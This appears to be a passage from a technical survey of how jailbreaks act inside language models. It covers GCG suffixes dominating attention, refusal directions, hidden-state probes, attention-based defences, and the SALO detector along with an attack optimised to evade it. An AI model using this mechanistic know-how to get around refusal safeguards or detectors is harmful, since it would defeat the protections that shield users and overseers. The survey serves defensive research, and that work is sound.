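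$$D_P^{(l)} = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in P} c_j^{(l)}\right) \cdot y^{(l)}}{\lVert y^{(l)} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is large when the part adds a long vector that points the same way as the total output. Dividing by the squared length of the total makes the scores of all the parts sum to one. A part whose vector points against the total has a negative score, so another part can score above one.

The next table shows the calculation for an invented layer with one head and vectors of two numbers. For simplicity, each part of the prompt is a single token.

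| Part of the prompt | Attention share | Vector after the head's matrix | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.15 |
| Harmful request | 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.10 |
| Suffix | 0.2 | (15, −1) | (3, −0.2) | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (4, 0) | 1.00 |

The suffix's dominance is the dot product of (3, −0.2) and (4, 0) divided by 16, or 12/16 = 0.75. The request and the suffix have the same attention share, but the suffix's dominance is 7.5 times the request's. The template receives most of the attention but has little effect on the output.

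Ben-Tov and colleagues first compared two versions of one harmful instruction on Gemma2-2B. One ended with a row of exclamation marks and failed as a jailbreak, while the other ended with a GCG suffix and succeeded. With the GCG suffix, the instruction's dominance began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated the output after layer 15.

They then averaged dominance over the upper half of the layers for the six kinds of suffix described earlier, each paired with the same 30 instructions. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. Length can't account for the difference, because all the suffixes were about 20 tokens long. Unusual text and a forceful tone can't account for it either, because the comparison included random words and aggressive demands. The result was similar when they averaged over all layers.

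One of the other kinds, a handwritten jailbreak that demands cooperation, had much lower dominance than the GCG suffixes, so extreme dominance may be characteristic of optimised suffixes rather than of jailbreaks in general. Successful GCG prompts strongly suppressed the instruction's contribution, while dominance varied widely among the failed ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as the share of their 741 instructions on which it succeeds. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. To test whether dominance is related to universality, they averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of harmful instructions.

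In layer 20, average dominance and universality had a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation was close to zero in the first and last layers. Choosing the best layer could have inflated the figure, but the layer was chosen using ten instructions, and 20 others gave similar values. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, the highest correlation was 0.62, in layer 21.

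A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, with dominance accounting for roughly 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in the suffixes' ranks. The correlation is across suffixes, not individual attempts. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts that the model refused, more universal suffixes still tended to have higher dominance. Dominance is therefore more than a by-product of a successful jailbreak, but a suffix can have high dominance on a request that the model refuses.

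A simpler measure in this study, based on the top 1% of raw attention weights from the suffix to the last template token, also correlated with universality. Large weights and large contributions may often go together for suffixes from one attack on one model, but this is less likely when a researcher compares ordinary words with template markers.

Dominance measures the size of a contribution along the block's total output, so it can't show whether the suffix adds something that favours compliance. Yin, Han and Li address this more directly. For each token, they multiply the attention weight by the transformed vector's component along a direction linked to refusal, then standardise the result against benign prompts. The request tokens' median contribution was within 0.15 of zero in both the heads that jailbreaks weakened and those they strengthened. The wrapper tokens' median was about −1.5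 in the weakened heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

The difference between these heads therefore comes from what the wrapper adds, so an attention share calculated only on the request could miss it completely. Experiments that switch such heads off, or that block or copy attention between positions, are causal tests and are discussed later.

### Defences that change attention

If low attention to the request helps a jailbreak succeed, restoring that attention might prevent it. Hu and colleagues first examined two existing defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the tokens that seem most important to the jailbreak, and SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. As they strengthened either defence, GCG attacks succeeded less often and the attention rate rose.

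They then proposed attention sharpening, a defence that acts directly on attention. It divides each raw attention score by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising every weight to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results. This concentrates the head on whatever already received the most attention. With *T* = 0.5, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and then about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling.

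The most attended token may be part of the wrapper, in which case sharpening reduces attention to the request even further. Hu and colleagues argue that the attack fails either way. The model detects the harm and refuses if attention concentrates on the request, but if it concentrates on the wrapper, the model attends too little to the request to give a relevant answer. A drop in attack success therefore doesn't establish that the model refused because it attended to the request again.

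Ben-Tov and colleagues rank, by attention weight, the vectors that attention carries from the user's tokens to the template tokens after the message. They then reduce the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can run on any prompt.

The table gives the results for both defences. AlpacaEval's win rate is the share of 805 ordinary instructions for which a judge prefers the model's reply to an older reference model's.

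| Defence | Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpening | Gemma2-9B | 100% → 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |
| Attention sharpening | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Attention sharpening | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Attention sharpening | Mistral-7B | 100% → 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |
| Suppressing dominant vectors | Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
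| Suppressing dominant vectors | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Suppressing dominant vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

The success rates before the defence reflect how each team chose its test prompts. Hu and colleagues collected only successful jailbreaks, from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot prompting and PAIR, which uses another language model to write the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 1,500 GCG prompts per model, of which 60% had succeeded. The two studies also report very different win rates for undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so it makes sense to compare changes within each study, not absolute rates across studies.

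Averaged over the four models, attention sharpening lowered attack success from 1.00 to 0.51 and the win rate from 83.15% to 80.72%. Token Highlighter did slightly better, with an attack success of 0.48 and a win rate of 82.91%, but it needs an extra gradient calculation for each prompt. SmoothLLM lowered attack success to 0.29, but its win rate was only 66.06%. Hu and colleagues tried to set the defences to similar levels of attack success, but even the weakest SmoothLLM setting they tested fell well below that level. Some of SmoothLLM's larger loss in quality may therefore come from its being a stronger defence.

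Suppressing the dominant vectors lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects, by one percentage point or less. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the method only against GCG, the attack that led them to it, and used suffixes optimised before the defence was in place. An attacker who knew about the defence might find suffixes that avoid it.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG against models that already had attention sharpening. Average attack success was 0.42 without the defence, 0.34 at temperature 0.4, and 0.23 at 0.2. Much of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 0.63 to 0.11 at the lowest temperature, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.11 to 0.09. They did not run the same test with the other attacks.

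Kadali and Papalexakis tried removing attention outputs from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour disabled. They used a classifier to estimate how strongly each layer responded to a jailbreak. Skipping the attention blocks it flagged disrupted 61 of 100 jailbreaks, most of which relied on personas or role-play. Skipping the outputs of whole layers disrupted 78. These counts include garbled or truncated replies, so a disrupted attack does not necessarily mean that the model refused. The larger effect of skipping whole layers suggests that attention outputs carry only part of what a jailbreak changes.

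## Following hidden states across layers and tokens

Following hidden states across layers and tokens can capture what attention shares miss, including what the MLP blocks add to a hidden state and information that reaches the last position through another token.

### Up a column or along a row

For the 17-token lock prompt, a model with 32 layers computes 17 × 32 = 544 hidden states, not counting the embeddings. These states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Researchers usually follow a single column or row.

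A column keeps the position fixed, usually at the last token, and goes up through the layers from $h_{17}^{(1)}$ to $h_{17}^{(32)}$. Each vector is the previous one plus what its layer added, so a sudden change between layers 14 and 15 must come from layer 15. A row keeps the layer fixed and goes along the text into the reply, for example $h_{4}^{(15)}, h_{5}^{(15)}, h_{6}^{(15)}$ and so on. Neighbouring vectors in a row belong to different tokens, so some of the change between them just reflects different words.

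Researchers can use adversarial suffixes to check their code. Later text can't affect earlier positions, so the hidden states for the plain and attacked prompts should match until the suffix begins. If they don't, the positions are probably misaligned.

### Five measures

In the table, *h* is the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and $\mu_c$ is the average of *h* over a class of prompts *c*, such as prompts the model refused.

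| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a class mean | $\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$ or $1 - \cos(h, \mu_c)$ | How close a prompt is to a typical member of the class |
| Cosine between conditions | $\cos(h_{\text{wrapped}}, h_{\text{plain}})$ | How far the wrapper turns the state for one request |
| Norm | $\lVert h \rVert$ | How long the vector is |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$ | Distance relative to the spread of the class |
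| Linear probe | $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ | Whether a weighted sum of the entries predicts a label |

Hidden states usually get longer with depth, which affects ordinary distance most. Suppose that at layer 10 the refused prompts average (4, 3), the answered prompts average (5, −1), and a jailbreak gives (5, 0). The jailbreak is about 3.2 from the refused mean and 1 from the answered mean. If every vector has doubled by layer 20, these distances become 6.3 and 2. A graph would show the jailbreak moving away from the refused prompts, although only the scale has changed. The cosine distance to the refused mean is 0.2 at both layers. Dividing each ordinary distance by the distance between the two class means also removes the effect of scale.

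If one entry of the hidden state is very large in every prompt, the cosine can hide differences in the other entries. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 even though their second entries have opposite signs. Subtracting the average over all prompts before computing the cosine makes such differences visible.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how much the class varies in each direction. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. A state that differs from the mean by (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while one that differs by (0, 5) has a distance of 5, because the class rarely varies that much along the second axis. Estimating the matrix takes a lot of data. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, it has about 8.4 million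 distinct values, and it has no inverse unless the class contains more than 4,096 prompts. Researchers with fewer prompts have to reduce the number of dimensions or simplify the matrix first.

A linear probe learns the weights *w* and offset *b* from labelled prompts, and the sigmoid function σ turns the probe's linear output into a probability. Researchers report the probe's accuracy or F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class that the probe flags). If a probe flags 50 prompts, 40 of which are among the 80 jailbreaks in the data, its precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

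A probe with 4,096 weights and only 200 training prompts can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so only its results on held-out prompts are informative. Researchers also tend to train a new probe at each layer. If accuracy stays high from layer 5 to layer 30, some feature predicts the label at every layer, but that feature may be an odd writing style at layer 5 and something much closer to refusal at layer 30.

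### Separation by layer

Kadali and Papalexakis trained a separate classifier at each layer of eight models. Three were base models, three were instruction-tuned, one was the previously described Llama model without refusals, and one was Mamba, which processes text without attention.

For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one axis for prompts (*n*), one for token positions (*t*) and one for the entries of the hidden state (*k*). They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

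$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

For pattern *r*, the *b*, *c* and *a* values give its strength at each token position, in each entry and in each prompt, respectively. The *a* values reduce each prompt to 20 numbers, which the classifier used to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts. F1 scores were high in all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already separable in early layers.

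It is hard to read this as evidence about refusal, because the hidden states of the base models, which had no safety training, also separated the prompts. The jailbreaks were mostly persona prompts, role-play and fake instructions, so a classifier trained on prompt labels may well have detected writing style. It may even have detected length, because every prompt must fill the same number of positions in the block, and shorter prompts need padding.

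Kadali and Papalexakis also compared hidden-state norms, averaged at each token position over the prompts of each type. The maps were broadly similar for benign prompts and jailbreaks, especially in Llama and Mistral, with small local differences. Norms can miss differences between prompt types because a vector can change direction substantially without changing length. Averaging by position can also hide differences, since position 50 may fall inside the request in one prompt and inside a role-play frame in another.

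They also intervened on the model by making it skip any layer at which the classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. This disrupted 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts normally (92 when it skipped only attention outputs).

The benign figure depends heavily on the classifier, though. If the classifier rarely flags a layer on benign prompts, the model skips few layers and answers normally. The paper has no control in which the model skips the same number of randomly chosen layers on jailbreak prompts, so the 78 disrupted jailbreaks may only show that a model missing several layers writes poor replies. The test jailbreaks also came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. Most of the 22 that were not disrupted used personas or role-play, with instructions repeated throughout the prompt.

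### Separating jailbroken, refused and benign states

Outcome labels make the comparison more informative. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied vision-language models, which accept an image along with text. Adding an image to a harmful request can be enough to make the model answer it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate on one dataset by 28.13%.

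One explanation is that the image stops the model from detecting harm. If so, jailbroken prompts should have hidden states like those of benign prompts. Wei and colleagues argue that earlier evidence for this came from requests whose harmful part had been moved from the text into the image, so the rewording could have caused the effect. They kept the harmful text intact, separated the prompts the model refused from those it answered, and added a third group of benign image-text pairs.

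They first used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the hidden states varied most, then plotted the states along the first two. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first direction separated benign prompts from harmful ones, and the second separated refused prompts from jailbroken ones.

Wei and colleagues then analysed the hidden states in the full space, since plotting them loses information. By cosine distance, the jailbroken prompts were close to their own mean, and the refused and benign prompts were considerably further from it. A linear probe trained to separate the three classes reached nearly perfect F1 scores in the middle and deep layers. Many of the jailbroken replies also contained warnings about risk, illegality or ethics. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse.

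The evidence counts against the idea that the model represents jailbroken prompts as benign. It is less clear whether the third state is specific to jailbreaks. The benign pairs may differ from the harmful ones in source, subject and type of image, and refused and jailbroken prompts may also differ in topic. If a model refuses most requests about weapons and answers most requests about fraud, a probe that detects the topic will seem to detect the outcome. The distance test has a milder problem because a group will usually be closer to its own mean than other groups are.

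Their next step controls for topic better. For each prompt, they subtract the last hidden state without the image from the one with it:

$$\Delta h^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(\text{image, text}) - h^{(l)}(\text{text})$$

The request is the same in both terms, so the difference isolates what the image changed. Studies of text jailbreaks can make the same comparison with a wrapper in place of the image. Wei and colleagues then measure how much of the change lies along the direction from refused to jailbroken prompts, a projection of the kind covered in the next section.

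### Is there a safety boundary?

Studies of text models disagree about where in the network a jailbreak takes effect. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier work that points variously to early, middle and late layers, and that also disagrees about whether the change is gradual or sudden. Gao and colleagues suspected that small samples partly caused the disagreement, since many of these studies used around 100 prompts.

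Their own dataset has 32,507 prompts, including benign instructions from Alpaca, harmful prompts from several collections, and jailbreaks from seven attack methods, among them GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They took the hidden state at the last token in Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with 32 layers, and plotted it with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the original distances between points as closely as possible.

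In the plots, harmful prompts that failed to get an answer formed a cluster, while successful jailbreaks fell mostly outside it. The shift was largest in the early and middle layers. Gao and colleagues call the edge of the cluster a safety boundary. On this account, moving a prompt out of the cluster in any direction is enough for a jailbreak to work, even if the result doesn't resemble a benign prompt.

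To test this, they took harmful prompts that the model refused and shifted the hidden state at one layer by a distance *r* in a random direction. With no shift, the defence success rate (the share of harmful prompts that don't get a harmful answer) was above 99%. The rate fell as *r* grew, most steeply between 10 and 20 in the first layer and at larger distances in deeper layers. They concluded from this that the boundary expands with depth.

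Vector norms grow with depth, which offers a simpler explanation. A shift of 15 is large for a vector of length 20 and small for one of length 100, so deeper layers should tolerate larger shifts even if the distance to the boundary stays the same relative to vector length. A shift at a deep layer also passes through fewer later layers that could amplify it. Plotting the results against *r* divided by the typical norm at each layer would help separate these explanations. Shifting benign prompts by the same amounts would show whether the distances that stop refusals also damage ordinary answers.

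Their defence limits how far each entry *x* of the hidden state can stray from the layer's average entry μ:

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big) + \mu$$

With α = 2, β = 0.5 and μ = 0, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while an entry of 6 shrinks to 1.99. Applying the formula to selected layers stopped over 98% of attacks on average and lowered general performance by less than 2%. The share of jailbreak states within the region occupied by harmful prompts rose from less than 40% to 100%. However, the formula shrinks any extreme entry, whether or not it relates to refusal. The defence could work by undoing whatever makes jailbreak prompts unusual, so its success is only indirect evidence for a boundary around refused prompts.

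### What two-dimensional plots hide

Gao and colleagues also showed how much a PCA plot can depend on the sample. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated benign from harmful prompts at the first layer, and most jailbreaks were on the benign side. With 5,000 benign and 5,000 harmful prompts, no straight line separated the two groups, and half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. At layer 27, jailbreaks were close to benign prompts in a plot with 60 prompts per type but separate from both groups in a plot with 500.

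PCA axes depend on the data used to compute them, so adding benign prompts can move the jailbreaks on the plot even though their hidden states haven't changed. PCA also doesn't use labels, so if refused and jailbroken prompts differ along a direction that accounts for only 1% of the variation, the first two axes may not show the difference at all.

For the same reason, groups that overlap on a plot may not overlap in the full space. Gao and colleagues conclude from their plots that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign prompts in most layers of Vicuna. That claim is about a space with thousands of dimensions, and a probe tests it much more directly. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three newer text models, a linear probe distinguished harmful prompts from alarmingly worded harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. Vicuna may differ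 from these models, but its plots can't show whether a straight boundary exists in the full space.

The choice of benign prompts affects the results of every method. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the same seven jailbreak families from Llama-3.1-8B against four sets of benign prompts, and the layout changed with each set. They treat these plots as qualitative and draw no conclusion from them about separation in the full space.

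They measured the same problem with attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly. Across ten models, entropy separated harmful requests from grade-school maths problems with AUCs close to 1 in many layers. When ordinary harmless instructions replaced the maths problems, the AUCs were near 0.5 in many layers and below it in some. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so much of the first result must come from how maths problems differ from other text. A probe on hidden states could rely on the same difference.

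### A late fall in Llama-3.1-70B

A post by Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, shows how format can complicate measurements across layers. Hoffend wrote 300 sets of three prompts for Llama-3.1-70B: a base prompt, a paraphrase of it, and a variant that was either a harmful request or a jailbreak. At each of the 80 layers, the score was the cosine distance from base to variant minus the distance from base to paraphrase. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of rewording.

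For ordinary harmful variants, the score rose almost to the end of the network and then fell by 6% to 13%. For the 60 jailbreak variants, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. The model may detect the attack, and late layers may then override the detection. Hoffend also lists other explanations and says the study lacks the control it most needs, benign requests in jailbreak formatting.

Hoffend's jailbreak example is also hard to compare with the other categories, because its base prompt is already a request for help breaking into a car and the variant adds a fake system instruction. The score therefore measures the effect of the added text, whereas in the other categories it measures the difference between a harmless request and a harmful one. A late fall in the score could mean that the two car prompts become more alike as the model prepares the same kind of reply to both, perhaps a refusal.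 Distinguishing this from a successful override would require outcome labels for each prompt.

### Refusal signals before the last position

All the layer-wise results so far come from the end of the prompt, except those of Kadali and Papalexakis. Hu, Wang and colleagues studied every layer and token position using activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

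In their first example, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a question about making a bomb and an otherwise identical question about making a cake. They copied the hidden state at one position, over three consecutive layers, from the bomb run into the cake run and checked whether the model refused to discuss cake. Copying states from before the word that differed had no effect, as expected, because the prompts are identical up to that point. At that word, copying worked from the early layers onward. At the next token, the question mark, it had no effect in the early layers and its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last position.

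Forty pairs of prompts, aligned on the key word, gave similar results, with the effect moving to deeper layers at later tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory. In a test with 160 pairs on Llama-3.2-3B, patching the token after the key word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at the most effective layers, compared with about 30% for the last token.

Patching six tokens at once worked slightly better when the window ended at the last token than when it was at the key word. The prompts were so short that the two windows overlapped, so this comparison can't rank the positions. The experiment also shows only that a copied state is enough to cause a refusal. A state at the question mark can influence the reply through the rest of the prompt, while a state copied into a late layer at the last token is followed by very little computation. That difference alone could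 explain some of the gap.

Hu, Wang and colleagues then argue that a jailbreak may suppress refusal at the last position but leave the pattern at earlier positions in place. Within the request, the pattern always survives a suffix or prefilling (an attack that supplies the first words of the model's reply), because both come after the request and so they cannot change its states. AutoDAN is a more interesting test because its text surrounds the request and can change the request's states.

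The SALO detector looks for this pattern. It takes the hidden states of every token over about 11 middle layers and scans them with small filters, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens. It keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into one score. SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts, after those marked as jailbreaks were removed. Its threshold was set so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous.

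The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two projection methods each use a single direction, calculated from the difference between unsafe and benign training prompts.

| | Plain harmful requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no defence | 3.1% | 60.2% | 11.7% | 45.6% |
| Flagged by SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Flagged by a linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
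| Flagged by projection, last token | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Flagged by projection, average of all tokens | 31.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

SALO clearly does best overall, but the figures are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they seem. The last-token projection flagged only 13.3% of plain harmful requests, so its 0.4% on GCG is partly due to poor detection at this threshold, in addition to any suppression by the suffix. Averaging over all tokens flagged every attack but fewer than a third of the plain requests, which suggests that it was detecting the attacks' format. SALO could also be detecting format to some extent, because the results include no harmless requests in attack wrappers to rule this out.

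SALO's detection rates also include failed attacks. On Llama, GCG succeeded with 11.7% of prompts and SALO missed 14.6%, so in principle SALO could have missed every successful one. The evidence is much better on Mistral-7B, where AutoDAN succeeded with 96.8% of prompts and SALO flagged 98.8%, so SALO must have flagged nearly all the successful jailbreaks.

In an ablation of SALO, replacing the strongest response with the average lowered detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to 0%, so the useful signal seems to occupy only a few places in the grid. Using filters that see one token at one layer, and so have no information about the order of layers or tokens, lowered AutoDAN detection only to 98.0% and GCG detection from 85.4% to 80.0%. Most of SALO's advantage therefore seems to come from searching the whole prompt, and little from recognising a path.

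Hu, Wang and colleagues also attacked SALO by optimising suffixes for 70 harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-7B to lower the detector's score. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. Attack success also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%, because the suffixes that evaded SALO often drew the model away from the request. The optimisation ran for only 50 steps, so a longer attack might do better. The researchers also expect SALO to fail on encoded requests that the model can't decode, since these may never produce the pattern.

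### Following the reply

A row can continue into the reply or into a chain of thought. Yin, Leong and colleagues, for example, applied their refusal probe along the whole chain. This revealed the sharp drop at the template tokens just before the answer, which an average over the chain would have hidden.

A probe's refusal score may fall at template tokens for reasons unrelated to refusal, because hidden states change where ordinary text ends and template markers begin. Comparing models at the same markers helps, and so does intervening on the attention heads that lower the score, as Yin, Leong and colleagues did.

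Dang and colleagues tested a defence that weakens or reverses one layer's additions to the hidden state during generation. They used paired prefixes to measure how it changed hidden states over the course of a reply. They first let undefended Llama-3.1-8B write its reply once, for up to 48 tokens. At each step, they ran the text so far through the model with and without the defence, then compared the hidden states averaged over up to the last eight tokens. Both runs used the same text, so any difference comes from the defence.

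The same method could compare a plain request with a jailbroken one by giving both the same reply. But as with any fixed opening, the model may be processing a reply it would not have written in one of the two runs.

Dang and colleagues plotted their paths as circular diagrams, with an arrow for the refusal direction. With the defence on, the average angle moved towards the arrow for GCG prompts and away from it for harmless XSTest questions. They warn that the angle is not a cosine similarity with the refusal direction, because it comes from a PCA projection onto two dimensions. They also rescale the arrow after projecting it, so the plot doesn't show its projected length. Distance from the centre shows only the step number.

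The arrow's angle can be misleading. Suppose there are three dimensions, the plot keeps the first two, and the refusal direction is (0.1, 0, 0.995). Almost all of that direction lies in the dropped dimension, but after rescaling, the arrow points directly to the right.

| Hidden state | Angle from the arrow on the plot | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0° | 0.10 |
| (−1, 0, 10) | 180° | 0.98 |

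The first state is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction but looks perfectly aligned with it in the plot, and the second is almost parallel to it but looks exactly opposite. A plot of real hidden states drops thousands of dimensions, so the cosine has to be computed from the full vectors before any projection.

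## Projecting hidden states onto a refusal direction

Projecting a hidden state onto a direction reduces it to a single number, its length along that direction. To find the refusal direction, many researchers use a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, or a variant of it.

### From two sets of prompts to one direction

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each.
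2. Run the model on every prompt and record the hidden state at each layer and each post-instruction token.
3. For each layer and position, average the harmful prompts' hidden states to get $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and the harmless prompts' to get $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$, is the difference in means.
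5. Test these candidates on held-out prompts and keep one.
6. Divide it by its own length to get the unit vector $\hat r$.
7. For a new prompt, take the hidden state *h* and calculate the dot product $\hat r \cdot h$, which is the projection.

In step 5, Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal from the hidden states most reduced refusal of harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding it to the hidden states on harmless prompts had to make refusal more likely than not, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction from the last layers might do little more than raise the logit of "I", in which case the projection would only duplicate the logit measurement.

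The chosen directions came from very different depths, from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2-70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B. Some candidates barely qualified, such as the one for Llama-3-70B. Adding it to harmless prompts gave average log-odds of refusal of 0.126, a probability of about 53%, compared with 7.7, or nearly 100%, for Llama-3-8B. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

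### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and they average (4, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) on harmless prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects to 0.6×4 + 0.8×3 = 4.8 and the harmless mean to −0.2.

A jailbroken prompt with the state (3, 0) projects to 1.8. That is 2 above the harmless mean on a scale where the two means are 5 apart, so the prompt is 40% of the way up. The general formula for this rescaled position is

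$$\alpha(h) = \frac{\hat r \cdot h - \hat r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\hat r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \hat r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}}}$$

The next table adds two variations on the jailbroken state. One doubles it, and the other adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the refusal direction.

| State | Vector | Projection | Cosine | Rescaled position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
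| Harmless mean | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreak | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak, doubled | (6, 0) | 3.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak, shifted sideways | (6.2, −2.4) | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Doubling the hidden state doubles the projection but leaves the cosine at 0.60. The sideways shift reduces the cosine by more than half without changing the projection.

### Projection, cosine or rescaled position?

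The plain projection works well for comparing the same request with and without a jailbreak wrapper at one layer of one model. It has no natural unit, so a value of 1.8 is hard to interpret without the values for harmful and harmless prompts to compare it with.

The cosine is more useful when vector lengths differ, for example between layers. It may also be closer to what the rest of the model responds to, because transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard size, so (3, 0) and (6, 0) would look almost the same to the next block. However, a lower cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the refusal component has shrunk. In the sideways example, that component is unchanged but makes up a smaller part of the vector.

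The rescaled position is the best choice for comparing jailbreaks across layers or models. If every vector in the example, including the two means, doubled from one layer to the next, the jailbreak would still be at 0.40. But the measure becomes unstable where the means are close together. If they are only 0.1 apart, a shift of 0.05 in a prompt's projection changes its rescaled position by 0.5.

Rescaling also avoids treating a projection of zero as "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical hidden states are often far from the origin, so zero has no special meaning. A recurrent language model produced gibberish when they set the projection to zero, but coherent text when they set it to the harmless mean.

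The ends of the rescaled scale are averages, not thresholds, so there is no reason to assume that a model switches from answering to refusing at 0.5. Marshall and colleagues controlled refusal in Llama-3-8B most reliably by setting the position to about −0.5 or 1.5, beyond the two means.

### The suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues used cosines in the suffix experiment described earlier. The experiment took 128 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench and compared them without a suffix, with an adversarial suffix and with random suffixes. It also included 128 harmless instructions.

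The cosine similarity between the hidden state of each prompt's last token and the refusal direction was very high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with the random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

They then looked for the components responsible for the fall in the projection. A hidden state is the sum of many components' outputs, so its projection is the sum of their projections. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the projection on plain harmful instructions contributed much less when the adversarial suffix was added. These heads also attended less to the instruction and more to the suffix.

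The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model. It also doesn't show how much of the drop in cosine similarity came from a smaller component along the refusal direction and how much came from a larger component orthogonal to it.

### Larger tests of suffixes

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. For each model, they produced 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts and tried every suffix on the other 99 prompts, which gave 990,000 suffix-prompt pairs per model.

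In all four models, the average cosine was highest for harmful prompts without a suffix. The three least successful suffixes lowered it only slightly, while the three most successful lowered it a lot. The weak suffixes are a better control than random text because the same optimiser produced both them and the successful ones.

Ball and colleagues also measured the fall in the hidden state's dot product with the refusal direction, which they call the "suffix push", and the orthogonal shift, which is the length of the change at right angles to that direction. They then used logistic regression to relate these two measures, along with the prompt's starting dot product, to whether the jailbreak succeeded.

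Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure increases by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 by about 20.

| Model | Starting dot product | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
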